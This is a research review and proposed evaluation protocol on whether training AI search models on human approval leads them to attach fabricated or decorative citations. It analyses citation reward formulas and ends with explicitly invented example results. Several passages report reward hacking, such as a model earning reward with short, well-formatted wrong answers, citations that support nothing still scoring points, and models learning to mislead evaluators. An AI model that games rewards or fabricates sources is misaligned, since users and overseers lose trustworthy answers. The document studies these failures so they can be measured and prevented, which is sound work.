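Researchers have to assign citations at random to find out whether citations cause approval. Li and Aral (2025) did this in *Human Trust in AI Search* with 4,927 people in the United States. Participants read Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. One group saw clickable references, and another saw the same text without them.

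Adding references to identical text raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.12 points. Both effects are small but statistically clear.

Within the group that saw references, Li and Aral randomly replaced one reference in some answers. In five questions the replacement was a broken link, and in two it was a working link to an irrelevant page. Neither replacement significantly changed trust, and Li and Aral conclude that references build trust even when invalid.

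The evidence for this is much stronger for broken links than for irrelevant ones. Irrelevant links changed trust by −0.01 points with a standard error of 0.07, so they could lower trust by as much as having references raises it. The other references in each answer also stayed valid, so the experiment didn't test how people react when all the sources are bad.

In the smaller experiment by Ding and colleagues, trust fell when random links replaced all the relevant ones. Participants saw only a number until they moved the mouse over it, so random and relevant citations looked the same unless checked. The drop must therefore have come from the few answers that people checked, from suspicion that carried over to later answers, or from chance differences between the groups. Suspicion could plausibly have carried over, because 42 percent of the participants who saw citations checked at least one.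 When people checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than answers without citations, though they may have been doubtful to begin with.

A "check" in that experiment meant only hovering over the number to see the web address. Li and Aral recorded clicks, but counted every click on the page, including those on the rating questions. Participants who were shown references made 0.33 more clicks per page and stayed about six seconds longer, which suggests they opened a link on a minority of pages. Even participants who saw an invalid reference in their first answer, the one people spent the most time on, did not trust that answer significantly less.

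How an interface displays sources also affects how often people open them. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), an experiment with 394 people, participants clicked on sources an average of 0.85 times when they had to expand a list to see the details, but 0.32 times when hovering brought up a preview. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that people checked references most often with ChatGPT, where they hovered over them about 22 percent of the time and clicked about 12 percent. Users were mostly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate. A company that collects votes through an interface with previews may therefore get ratings from people who have seen a source's title but not its contents.

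None of these experiments asked people to choose between two answers, as preference training does. A more direct test would have people choose between two answers that differ only in their citations, and record which links they opened before choosing.

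## What training does to citing behaviour

Whether training on approval produces decorative citations depends on what raters prefer, what the reward model learns from those preferences, and how training then changes the model's citations. The studies of votes cover only the first of these, and their evidence is mostly correlational. Evidence on the other two has to come from studying training itself.

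Developers have trained models on people's judgements of cited answers since 2021, starting with OpenAI's WebGPT and followed in 2022 by DeepMind's GopherCite. Both systems showed raters the answer with passages quoted from its sources, so raters could check whether the passages supported the answer without opening a page. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators, although nobody had intended to train them to do so. Naboulsi considers this the earlier result closest to the idea that training produces fake citations.

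### Fabrication at each stage of training

Naboulsi followed open models through their training to see when they start to fabricate citations. None of the models could search. The study used 900 questions on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third of the questions concern well-known works, a third concern real but rarely cited works, and a third have no correct citation. Naboulsi published the hypotheses and analysis plan before running any model.

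The main analysis compares twelve checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. They come from three families: Tülu 3 in two sizes, both built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and OLMo 2. Each family starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Post-training then has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A final stage produces the released version.

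On questions about rarely cited works, an estimated 4.8 percent of base models' answers contained at least one fabricated citation, compared with 56.7 percent for the final versions. Naboulsi's checker made many mistakes, so the size of the gap is more reliable than either figure. The base models' low rate is also weak evidence of honesty, because they rarely cite anything and an answer without citations counts as free of fabrication. The OLMo base model gave a citation in 5 percent of its answers, compared with 76 percent for the final version.

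The table shows how the odds of a fabricated citation and the number of citations per answer changed at each stage. The odds are the probability that an answer contains a fabrication divided by the probability that it doesn't.

| Stage | Odds of fabrication, relative to base | Citations per answer, Tülu 8B | Tülu 70B | OLMo 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.0 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
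| DPO | 17.1 | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.33 |
| Final | 17.0 | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.31 |

Most of the rise comes at the supervised stage, before anyone has scored the model's own answers. A model that imitates cited answers may learn to cite whether or not it knows a suitable source. Raters' approval could have contributed only indirectly, if at all, for instance if the example answers came from models that had already gone through preference training.

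The DPO stage fits the approval explanation better. The odds of fabrication rise by about another 70 percent, though the intervals around the two odds ratios overlap. The number of citations per answer also rises by 53 to 75 percent in all three families. But the preferred answers in the DPO data may have differed from the rejected ones in many ways, and the study did not test DPO with the citations held constant. The final stage changes almost nothing. For the Tülu models, that stage rewards answers that a program can verify, much like an answer-only reward, so the result agrees with Khan and Bhuyan's null result for search agents.

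Post-training increased fabrication no more on questions about rarely cited works than on questions about well-known ones, contrary to Naboulsi's main prediction. Naboulsi expected that if models fabricate because training rewards it, the increase would be largest for rarely cited works, where a real answer exists but the model is unlikely to know it. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three checkpoints raised this to 83 percent, and the estimated effect was then slightly in the opposite direction.

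Naboulsi takes the broad rise as weakening the case that rewards are responsible. It may not weaken it much, because a rater who never checks citations would reward a fabricated one equally on every kind of question, which would also produce a broad rise. We would expect the same result if the models had simply learned that answers contain citations, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

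### Asking for citations

The clearest result comes from changing the prompt while keeping the model fixed. Naboulsi asked each question once with no further instruction and once with a request for at least two academic citations. The table shows the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation, first for the original twelve checkpoints and then for all fifteen.

| Models | No request | Request for citations |
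|---|---|---|
| 3 base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| 9 post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |
| 4 base models | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| 11 post-trained models | 35.2% | 74.9% |

Asking for citations roughly doubled fabrication in post-trained models. The three original base models fabricated less when asked, mostly because they stopped citing. The fourth, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained model, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8 to 71.7 percent. Naboulsi could not explain this, but it shows that the "base" label doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave.

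Answer length can't explain the whole effect of citation requests on fabrication. Asking for citations might produce longer answers, which have room for more mistakes, so Naboulsi also asked for a thorough answer of several paragraphs without mentioning sources. In the original post-trained models, fabrication was 28 percentage points higher with the request for citations than with the request for length (95 percent interval, 26 to 31). Without the correction for the faulty database lookup, the gap was still 13 points.

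The number of citations explains a good part of it, though. An answer fails if it contains even one fabrication, so answers with more citations fail more often. Across fifteen checkpoints, the request raised the odds of fabrication 6.8 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. That factor fell to 2.3 when Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations. The adjustment can't cleanly separate the effect of citing more from the rest of the request's effect, because the request itself made the models cite more.

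Instruction-following could explain all of this. Post-trained models follow the instructions in a prompt, and a model without a search tool can supply two requested citations only by recalling or inventing them. When a fourth prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation was 32 percent, compared with 68 percent under the neutral prompt. The models cited more when asked to and less when cautioned, and training need not have rewarded fabrication to produce this pattern. Naboulsi accepts that the study can't rule this explanation out.

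Naboulsi also trained a classifier to recognise fabricated citations from the internal state of the 8B Tülu model. Given one fabricated and one real citation, it would rank them correctly about 89 percent of the time. A classifier that had learned to separate true from false general statements did no better than chance on the same task. So the model's internal state carries information about which citations are fabricated, but this doesn't show that the model knows they are fake or intends to deceive anyone.

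These results transfer poorly to search agents, which typically fail by citing a real page that doesn't support the claim. Naboulsi's checker had a label for this failure but never assigned it, so the study's count of zero isn't evidence of how often it happened. Naboulsi nonetheless warns against assuming that search solves the problem, and cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time.

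### A reward that counts citations

To test whether a careless reward would favour the answers of post-trained models, Naboulsi built a preference model that used only four features: the number of citations, how well they followed a standard format, and how plausible the cited authors and journals looked. It scored the final OLMo model's answer higher than the base model's in 86 percent of 3,600 pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure was only 52 percent, counting each tie as half. Naboulsi concludes that the preference model rewards quantity and that plausible details add almost nothing.

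Only the first half of that conclusion is sound. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, almost certainly because neither answer cited anything. The final model gave no citation in about 850 of its 3,600 answers, and the base model rarely gave one. In the other 48 pairs, the preference model chose the final model's answer 38 times. Plausible details may therefore matter, but base models cite too rarely for this comparison to measure how much.

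A bigger limitation is that the preference model, trained on 14,400 Tülu answers, half from base models and half from post-trained ones, apparently learned to tell the two kinds apart rather than to predict which answer a person would choose. The experiment shows that a score based on the number of citations would favour the models that fabricate more. It doesn't show whether a reward model trained on human votes would score answers that way, and Hou and colleagues found that researchers' votes went slightly against answers with more citations.

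### What citation rewards pay for

Some developers do reward citations directly, with a language model checking support during training. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, describe an open agent with 8 billion parameters that writes long research reports. Its main reward comes from a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer to the question should contain. Many of the training questions come from Search Arena, but the reward doesn't use that site's votes. A smaller reward covers citations:

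citation reward = 0.6 × *F* + 0.4 × *V*

*V* is the share of cited passages that the agent really retrieved, and is 0 if the answer cites nothing. *F* averages a score over all the claims in the answer:

score for one claim = 2*rp* / (*r* + *p*)

For a claim with citations, *r* is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the cited passages support the claim fully, partly or not at all, and *p* is 1 if they are relevant and 0 if not. If both are 0, the score is 0. A claim without citations scores 1 if the judge model decides that it needs none, and 0 otherwise.

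Suppose that every claim in an answer needs a source. The formula then gives these rewards:

| What the answer cites | *F* | *V* | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passages that the agent never retrieved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieved passages that support none of the claims | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Retrieved passages that partly support every claim | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Retrieved passages that fully support every claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

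An answer with only decorative citations, none of which support its claims, earns 40 percent of the maximum. Removing the citations would mislead the reader less but reduce that to zero.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, adapted this reward for another 8B agent. They kept the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but replaced *V* with a more elaborate score for structure:

structure = *v* × *m* × (0.7 + 0.1*d* + 0.2*n*)

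Here *v* is the share of cited passages that the agent retrieved, and *m* is the share of cited claims longer than a few words. The term *d* measures how evenly the citations are spread through the answer, and *n* is the number of different passages cited, divided by six and capped at 1.

If all the links are valid and the claims are long enough but unsupported, *v* and *m* are both 1. An answer that cites six passages, ideally spread, then has a structure score of 1 and a citation reward of 0.40. An answer that cites one passage has an *n* of 1/6, and its reward would be 0.4 × 0.733, or 0.29, even if *d* were 0. The formula therefore gives a reward of between 0.29 and 0.40 for citations that support nothing.

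This counts for less in the agent's total reward, which weights the rubric at 0.5, the output format at 0.2, citations at 0.2 and searching at 0.1. Unsupported citations can therefore add at most 0.08 to the total through the citation reward. They can add another 0.04 through the format reward, a fifth of which depends on whether the answer has any citations. Perfect citations would add 0.24 in total, so an agent can earn half of the reward available for citing even if none of its sources support its claims.

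The agent still has a reason to improve once its citations are valid. Both agents write several answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. When every answer has valid citations, the structural part of the score is nearly the same for all of them, so an answer scores higher mainly by citing sources that better support its claims. Because of the 40 percent for structure, a bad citation scores higher than no citation, but it never scores higher than a good one.

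The incentive is worse for a claim that the agent can't support. The claim scores 0 with or without a citation, unless the judge model wrongly accepts the citation. If the judge accepts one such citation in five as full support, adding one raises the claim's average score to 0.2. Leaving the claim out would raise the average for the remaining claims, but the rubric may reward the agent for including it. A lenient judge can therefore cause a citation reward to encourage decorative citations, which the formula is meant to discourage.

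The formula should also discourage an agent from citing everything it found for every claim. Citation precision normally does this by judging each citation separately. In DR Tulu, however, the judge reads all the passages cited for a claim as one text and gives one verdict on relevance. If only one of ten cited passages supports the claim, a perfect judge would still give full marks for both support and relevance, so the nine useless citations would not lower the score.

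DR Tulu has one defence that doesn't depend on the formula. During training, a language model compares the agent's answers and adds items to the rubric, including penalties for undesirable behaviour it detects. Shao and colleagues give the example of answers that copy retrieved text word for word to maximise citation precision. The language model could add a similar penalty for answers that attach ten links to every sentence, but only if it detects them.

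### Results of rewarding support

On a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision from 65.3 percent after supervised training to 90.5 percent, and its recall from 51.6 to 71.6 percent. A different language model from the one used in training checked these citations, so the agent had not simply learned the quirks of its training judge.

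It is less clear how much of the gain came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues split one training run at step 650 and continued it to step 1,300 with and without that reward. The model scored 86.4 on the same benchmark with the reward and 86.7 without it. That score averages four measures, including citation precision and recall, so support can't have collapsed without the reward unless the other measures rose enough to offset the drop.

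In the main run, Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after step 650 because it had stopped improving and slowed training. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. This is the closest evidence in these studies of citing behaviour changing with the reward. It comes from practical decisions in a single run, not a controlled test, but it suggests that a model can keep citing well for hundreds of steps without the reward and still get worse over thousands.

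A rising reward doesn't prove that answers are getting better. A version of the agent trained without the supervised stage earned the highest reward during training but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suggest it may have exploited the judge model, but they also list other possible explanations, such as differences between the training and test rubrics.

Adding several rewards together can cause problems even when each is sensible. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 26 to 9 percent. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which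 earn two of the three rewards. It then gave so few correct answers that training could do little to reinforce them.

In the same paper, Yuan and colleagues report a milder result for citations. They trained Qwen3-4B on rewards that included correctness and citation quality, keeping the reward weights fixed. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations, the citation score rose from 39.0 to 44.6, while correctness fell from 22.2 to 18.0. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the citation score rose from 57.9 to 82.8 and correctness from 52.1 to 58.8. The citation score measures whether sources support the claims, so its rise on ELI5 doesn't indicate more decorative citations. The model may have made claims that were easier to source but less useful for answering the question. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since one method that adjusts the reward weights during training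 reached a citation score of 60.5 on ELI5 and kept correctness at 21.2.

### Rewarding independent sources

Neither DR Tulu's citation reward nor DeepRubric's checks whether the cited sources are independent of each other. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had all passed a check of the final answer. In 33 percent of them, the sources cited for the main claim all went back to the same origin. Another 9 percent had no valid citation for that claim.

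They built a benchmark and trained small reward models to detect such problems. A judge works through up to six layers and stops at the first failure. An answer that fails at layer *y* gets a reward of (*y* − 1)/6, and an answer that passes every layer it reaches gets 1.

| Layer | What the answer must do | Reward for failing here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cite an existing page on the right topic for its main claim | 0 |
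| 2 | Cite at least two sources that support the claim | 0.17 |
| 3 | Cite sources with independent origins | 0.33 |
| 4 | Acknowledge any conflict between the sources | 0.50 |
| 5 | Stay within what the sources support or, if they conflict, state which source takes which position | 0.67 |
| 6 | If the sources conflict, weigh them sensibly | 0.83 |

The first layer's instructions tell the judge to pass a citation to an existing, relevant page even if the claim goes beyond the source or distorts it. Zhao and colleagues wanted such answers to reach the fifth layer, where the judge looks for overstatement. This makes sense for a diagnosis, but when the score is used as a reward, an answer that overstates what two independent sources agree on gets 0.67, while one that reports a single source exactly stops at the second layer and gets 0.17. If the sources conflict, the judge checks only attribution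 at the fifth layer, with no explicit check for overstatement.

Zhao and colleagues then used one of their reward models to train Qwen3-8B for 200 steps. The retrieved pages were fixed, so the model learned only to write answers from them, and the reward did not depend on whether the answer was right. An independent judge assigned labels using the number of the failed layer, or 7 for a full pass. On 512 questions, the average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

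Much of that gain came from learning to cite at all. The number of answers that failed the first layer fell from 186 to 20, while the average label among answers that passed it rose only from 3.88 to 4.32. Citing is partly a matter of learning a format. In a related test, the smaller Qwen3-4B's reasoning included a plan to cite a source in 74 of 256 cases, but the model produced a citation marker in only eight of those.

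The model also didn't get better at passing the fifth layer, which catches overstatement. Before training, 53 of the 98 answers that reached this layer failed it (54 percent). After training, 123 of 206 failed (60 percent). This doesn't prove that overstatement got worse, because the two groups contain different questions and the layer also covers attribution. The reward produced more citations and more independent sources, but there is no sign that it made claims more careful.

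### How strong the causal chain is

The claim that training changes citing behaviour has the best evidence of any in the chain. DR Tulu and the Yuanbao experiment show that models respond quickly when a reward depends on citations. But both rewards check the content of the sources at least partly, and both mostly improved citations. The approval explanation requires models to respond similarly to a reward that ignores whether sources support the claims. That is plausible, since training optimises whichever score it is given, but none of these researchers trained a search agent on such a reward and counted its unsupported citations before and after. Naboulsi's DPO stage comes closest, but its models couldn't search.

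Whether a reward model learns to value unsupported citations depends largely on its input. If it receives only the question and the answer, it can count the links but can't detect whether a linked page supports the sentence, except from hints in the wording. Suppose raters check every source, prefer citations that support the answer and dislike those that don't. As long as most citations are good, the votes will on average favour answers with citations, and the reward model will learn to reward all citations. This reward model could therefore teach decorative citing even when the raters are careful.

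Researchers who compared scientific answers voted against extra citations, so a reward model trained on their votes should give a lower score to an answer that repeats its citations. Whether training encourages more or fewer citations therefore depends on whose votes a company collects and how its interface displays sources. Training a general search agent on ordinary users' votes is more likely to encourage extra citations, but the evidence for this comes from correlations in one large dataset and from experiments that measured trust instead of choices.

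Neither DR Tulu's formula nor DeepRubric's measures reliance, so both reward a post-rationalised citation as much as a faithful one if the passage supports the claim. Such training could improve every support score while leaving post-rationalised citations as common as before. It could even make them more common if finding a matching passage for a finished sentence is easier than writing the sentence from the source.

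## An evaluation built from these methods

None of the studies described so far measured support, reliance, raters' approval and the effect of training on the same search agent. So nobody can yet follow a preference for citations from raters' votes, through the reward, to a model's answers. The following protocol is a proposal for doing that. It takes most of its steps from existing studies and has four parts:

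| Part | What the researchers vary | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Nothing | Support for cited claims, and missing citations |
| Reliance | The pages the agent reads | Changes in its claims and citations |
| Approval | The citations attached to a fixed answer | Which answers raters choose |
| Training | The citation reward | Changes in the other three results |

The researchers should publish their main outcomes, sample sizes and stopping point in advance. In Naboulsi's study, an interim test suggested that the drift in the checker affected some prompts more than others (p = 0.04), but the complete data showed no clear evidence of this (p = 0.12).

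### Auditing support

The audit adapts the human audits of medical papers. The researchers draw 330 questions, 66 from each of five types: settled facts, recent events, health and law, disputed issues, and questions that no web page answers. Results from one type may not hold for another, as Rao and colleagues found for dead links and Khan and Bhuyan for planted words. The unanswerable questions, which Naboulsi also used, test whether an agent cites a source even when none has the answer.

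For each answer, raters first mark every claim that needs a source and count those without a citation. Baethge and Jergas found no medical audit that did this. Raters can cover the whole answer because this step doesn't require reading the sources. The researchers then draw five of the answer's cited claims at random for a full check. If some answers have many more cited claims than others, the researchers give the sampled claims from those answers more weight in the analysis.

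Two raters independently read each cited page in full and compare it with the claim, and a third settles disagreements. They don't know which model wrote the answer, and all answers use the same citation format so that the layout doesn't reveal it. They record two things:

- the severity of any error: major, minor or secondary;
- the type of error, using the nine categories that Liu and colleagues developed for VeriCite.

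Raters record both the type and the severity of an error because a wrong number can be trivial or disastrous. They can record several errors for one claim. According to Baethge and Jergas, wrong quotations contained an average of 1.15 errors each in the five medical audits that reported this. Raters include pages that won't open in the total, but under a separate heading.

Such labels are hard to apply consistently, as Sarol and colleagues' students found. The raters should therefore practise on shared examples, then report their agreement on major and minor errors separately.

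### Seeding known miscitations

Human labels can be wrong, and a random sample may contain few examples of a rare error. Researchers can avoid both problems by seeding: inserting errors themselves and counting how many the checker catches.

In *SCIENTIST CREW*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) used seeding to test a team of 30 AI agents that write and check scientific papers. They changed five citations in four sentences of a finished paper to point to works that didn't support the text. For example, a sentence about robust loss functions now cited a paper on loss correction, a different technique. The agent that checks citations flagged all five in each of three runs and raised no false alarms on six untouched citations.

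This demonstrates the method well but is weak evidence about the checker. With five errors, a perfect score is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 48 percent, and repeating the test on the same five adds little. The agent also read only abstracts. A citation to the wrong paper is fairly easy to detect, and real errors may be subtler. When two people audited five finished papers for Nguyen and Bagci, they found one faulty citation among 82 citing sentences, and it partly supported its sentence.

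The protocol therefore uses 240 seeds, 30 for each VeriCite category except "Other". Some replace the cited page with another from the same search, and others change the claim, for example by turning a finding about one city into a finding about a country. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) describes three checks on each entry in its benchmark of altered references before use. In this protocol, two people confirm that the source fails to support each seeded claim. Another 240 correct claims receive harmless rewording, in case the checker reacts to signs of editing.

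The human raters also receive the seeds, mixed in with ordinary claims, because raters miss errors too. The researchers leave all seeds out of the agent's error rate. They calculate the checker's sensitivity for each category of error, then average the results, weighting each category by how often the raters found that kind of error in real answers. An unweighted average would depend on how many seeds of each kind the researchers wrote.

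### How many claims to check

Suppose the researchers want to distinguish an error rate of 16 percent from one of 12 percent. They want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (80 percent power) at the usual 5 percent significance level. If all claims were independent, each arm of the comparison would need

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

= 7.85 × (0.1344 + 0.1056) / 0.04² ≈ 1,180 claims.

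But claims in the same answer tend to fail together, for instance because the agent misread a page it cites throughout. If the raters check *m* claims per answer and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With 20 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Each arm then needs about 3,400 claims, from 171 answers.

Checking only five claims per answer reduces the factor to 1.4. The evaluation then requires about 1,650 claims from 330 answers, so the agent writes almost twice as many answers but the raters read fewer than half as many sources. This is worthwhile because reading sources costs far more than generating answers. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption that a pilot study should test. At 0.3, five claims per answer would require about 2,600 claims per arm, and 20 per answer would require about 7,900.

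Replacing the raters with an imperfect checker increases the required sample further. A checker with a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.90 would measure the two error rates as 20.9 and 18.2 percent. Detecting that smaller gap takes about 3,330 claims per arm before accounting for clustering. The protocol therefore uses human ratings for its main comparison. The researchers also run the checker on every cited claim to see whether repeated training runs agree, and they correct its results separately for each model. They shuffle the models' answers together before checking so any drift in the checker affects all models alike.

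For the margins of error, the researchers resample whole questions instead of single claims, as Khan and Bhuyan did.

### Testing reliance on the same claims

The researchers next take one audited claim from each answer and rerun the agent five times under each of these conditions:

| Condition | What changes |
|---|---|
| Unedited | Nothing |
| Planting | A page that the answer did not cite gains four words from the claim, at a random position |
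| Filler | The same page gains four unrelated words in the same place |
| Removal | The cited page and every known copy of the fact disappear |
| Control removal | The same number of uncited pages disappear, none of which contains the fact |
| Alteration | A plausible false value replaces the true one wherever it occurs |

The unedited runs show how often claims and citations change by chance. The filler shows the effect of any small edit, which Khan and Bhuyan's main control couldn't show. They found that the four chosen words reappeared in 60 to 74 percent of answers when nobody had planted anything. The analysis should therefore count every run, not only those in which the words reappear, as Wallat and colleagues did.

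*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) shows the value of removing uncited material as a control. The agent in the study answered questions by exploring a network of linked people, places and other entities. Removing the entities it had cited cut its accuracy from 76 to 36 percent. Removing the same number of other entities left accuracy at 84 percent, a gain of two questions out of 25. The drop therefore came from losing the cited entities, not from the removal of entities in general.

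An uncited page can also affect the response. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality and cited the two right documents. Removing one of the cited documents made little difference, but removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations. Repeating the run with no documents removed would show how much of this is ordinary variation.

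The agent must also be unable to get the fact another way. *MuninAI* (2026) tested a research assistant on 50 questions, with and without the source papers in its collection, and switched off outside requests so the assistant couldn't fetch the missing papers online. Search agents also write notes as they work, and these may contain the fact, so each rerun should start from a point before the removed page first appeared.

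Removing a passage can't show whether the model relied on it when the model also remembers the fact. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value in the retrieved passages, usually a date, and checked whether the model's answer followed the change. Six small models still gave the original value in 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the cases that could be decided. On one of the models, the removal-based method ContextCite identified these cases no better than chance.

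Alteration, by contrast, can overstate reliance. A 7-billion-parameter model could produce 220 of the original values without any documents, yet it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases. Given the original passage, it could have answered from either the passage or memory. The two tests therefore set limits on the true rate of reliance. If a claim disappears when the fact is removed from the sources, the model relied on them for it. If the model repeats the old value and still cites the altered page, it didn't rely on that page for the value. In all other cases, reliance remains uncertain.

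The alteration has to be thorough. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the correct year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". The unedited titles roughly doubled the measured rate of answering from memory.

The researchers count reliance as shown if the claim appears in at least four of the five unedited runs and at most one of the five removal runs. They apply the same rule to the control removals to measure its false-alarm rate. The planting test measures only how often wording attracts a citation, so they report it separately from the main results. They sort the claims into a two-by-two table of support and reliance instead of combining the two into one score, because a gain in one could hide a loss in the other.

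### The citation-swap experiment

The approval part tests whether raters reward support or just the presence of links. The researchers prepare accurate answers in three versions with identical text:

- one cites pages that support its claims;
- one cites pages on the same topic that don't support them;
- one has no citations.

Each rater compares one of the three versions with the same competing answer, so any difference in how often the versions win must come from their citations or from chance. Showing two copies of the same text side by side would be simpler, but raters would immediately realise that the experiment was about citations.

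The supporting and unsupporting pages come from similar websites and have similar-looking links, so the unsupporting pages are harder to spot than the random links that Ding and colleagues used. Two people confirm that none of the unsupporting pages backs its claim. These pages replace every reference, whereas Li and Aral's experiment replaced only one. The cited versions have either a few citations or many, so the votes can be compared to see whether raters prefer more.

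The researchers randomly assign half the raters to a group that must open every cited page and judge whether it supports the claim before voting. The others may open pages if they wish. Assignment is random because people who choose to check, as in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, may already be doubtful. Having to check could make raters more suspicious of every answer, so the key result is the gap, within each group, between versions whose citations support the claims and versions whose citations don't.

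Distinguishing a 50 percent win rate from a 55 percent win rate takes about 1,560 votes per version in each group. If each rater casts ten votes, and votes from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, it takes about 2,260. Rounding up to 2,400 gives 14,400 votes in total, from 1,440 people.

### Varying the reward

Naboulsi concludes that proving that a reward causes fabricated citations would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. The same is true of decorative citations. The researchers start with one model that already knows how to search and cite, so that learning the citation format doesn't look like an improvement. They train four copies on the same questions, with the same saved pages and the same reward for correct answers. Only the citation reward differs:

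- The answer-only copy gets none.
- The unchecked-approval copy gets a score from a reward model trained on the votes of people who didn't have to open the sources.
- The checked-approval copy gets a score from a reward model trained on the votes of people who did.
- The judged-support copy gets a score from a language model that reads the cited pages.

Both reward models see the cited pages, so any difference between them comes from the votes. The three citation rewards have the same scale and weight. In *Chaining the Evidence*, a 4-billion-parameter model performed best with a weight of 0.3 on its evidence reward and got worse at higher weights, so the researchers should choose the weight in a pilot. Training the unchecked-approval copy at a second weight would show whether a stronger reward has a stronger effect.

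The judged-support reward needs a judge with strict instructions. The judge in Zhu and colleagues' system rates a claim as fully supported if "most information" in it has support, which would reward partly supported claims. The reward also needs to penalize irrelevant citations, as in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026).

Two ablation studies, in which researchers remove part of a reward, suggest the effects could be large. *RSAT* (2026) covers small models that answer questions about tables and cite individual cells. Removing the reward for faithfulness, which in this paper seems to mean support, cut one model's faithfulness score from 0.977 to 0.117. The model still cited real cells in the right format, and its answers were about as accurate as before. In *MCite-RL* (2026), where models cite regions of page images, removing the citation rewards lowered citation precision from 36 to 21 percent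 and answer accuracy from 60 to 54 percent.

Neither study used human approval as a reward. Comparing two trained models can't show whether one reward made citations worse or the other made them better, so the protocol also audits the starting model. It tracks accuracy and answer length as well.

The result would count as learned decoration if, compared with the answer-only copy, the unchecked-approval copy

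1. wins more votes from new raters who need not open the sources;
2. gives more citations per answer; and
3. has the same or a lower share of citations that support their claims.

The researchers would need to define "the same," because a small study could miss a real improvement. They could count results as the same only if the 95 percent interval excludes an improvement of 4 points or more.

A flat share of supporting citations is also weaker evidence than a falling one. If an agent goes from 20 citations to 25 and 88 percent of them still support their claims, the number of supporting citations rises from 17.6 to 22. This helps readers if the new citations cover claims that had none, but not if they repeat what other citations already show, so the researchers should also report the number of fully supported claims per answer.

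Answers could also win more votes because the text improved. To test this, another group compares the same answers with the citations hidden. If the advantage remains, the citations didn't cause it.

### Invented results from start to finish

The following numbers are invented to show how the parts fit together. The approval experiment comes first because its votes train two of the reward models. The table shows how often each version beat the competing answer.

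| Version | Raters who need not open sources | Raters who must open them |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 57% | 59% |
| Similar but unsupporting citations | 56% | 42% |
| No citations | 50% | 50% |

In the first group, citations raise an answer's chance of winning by 6 or 7 percentage points whether or not they support the answer. The one-point gap between the two cited versions has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so these raters might slightly prefer citations that support the answer. Raters who must open the sources clearly judge an answer less favorably when its citations don't support it.

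The researchers then train the four copies and audit their answers. In this example, each answer has 30 claims that need a source, and each cited claim has one citation. "Wins" are votes by new raters who prefer a copy's answer to the starting model's. These raters don't have to open the sources.

| Model | Citations per answer | Citations that support their claim | Supported claims per answer | Wins | Reliance shown |
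|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20 | 88% | 17.6 | | 65% |
| Answer-only | 20 | 88% | 17.6 | 50% | 65% |
| Unchecked approval | 22 | 80% | 17.6 | 56% | 59% |
| Checked approval | 21 | 91% | 19.1 | 53% | 66% |
| Judged support | 22 | 94% | 20.7 | 53% | 51% |

The unchecked-approval copy meets the definition of learned decoration. It wins more votes and adds two citations per answer, but the number of supported claims doesn't change. The share of its citations that support their claims is 8 points lower than for the answer-only copy, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 11. With the citations hidden, the copy wins only 51 percent of votes, so most of its advantage comes from the citations. An audit that counted only missing citations would show an improvement, because these fall from ten per answer to eight.

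The checked-approval copy improves on both support and the number of supported claims. This suggests that unchecked votes are the cause, because the two copies differ only in whose votes trained the reward model.

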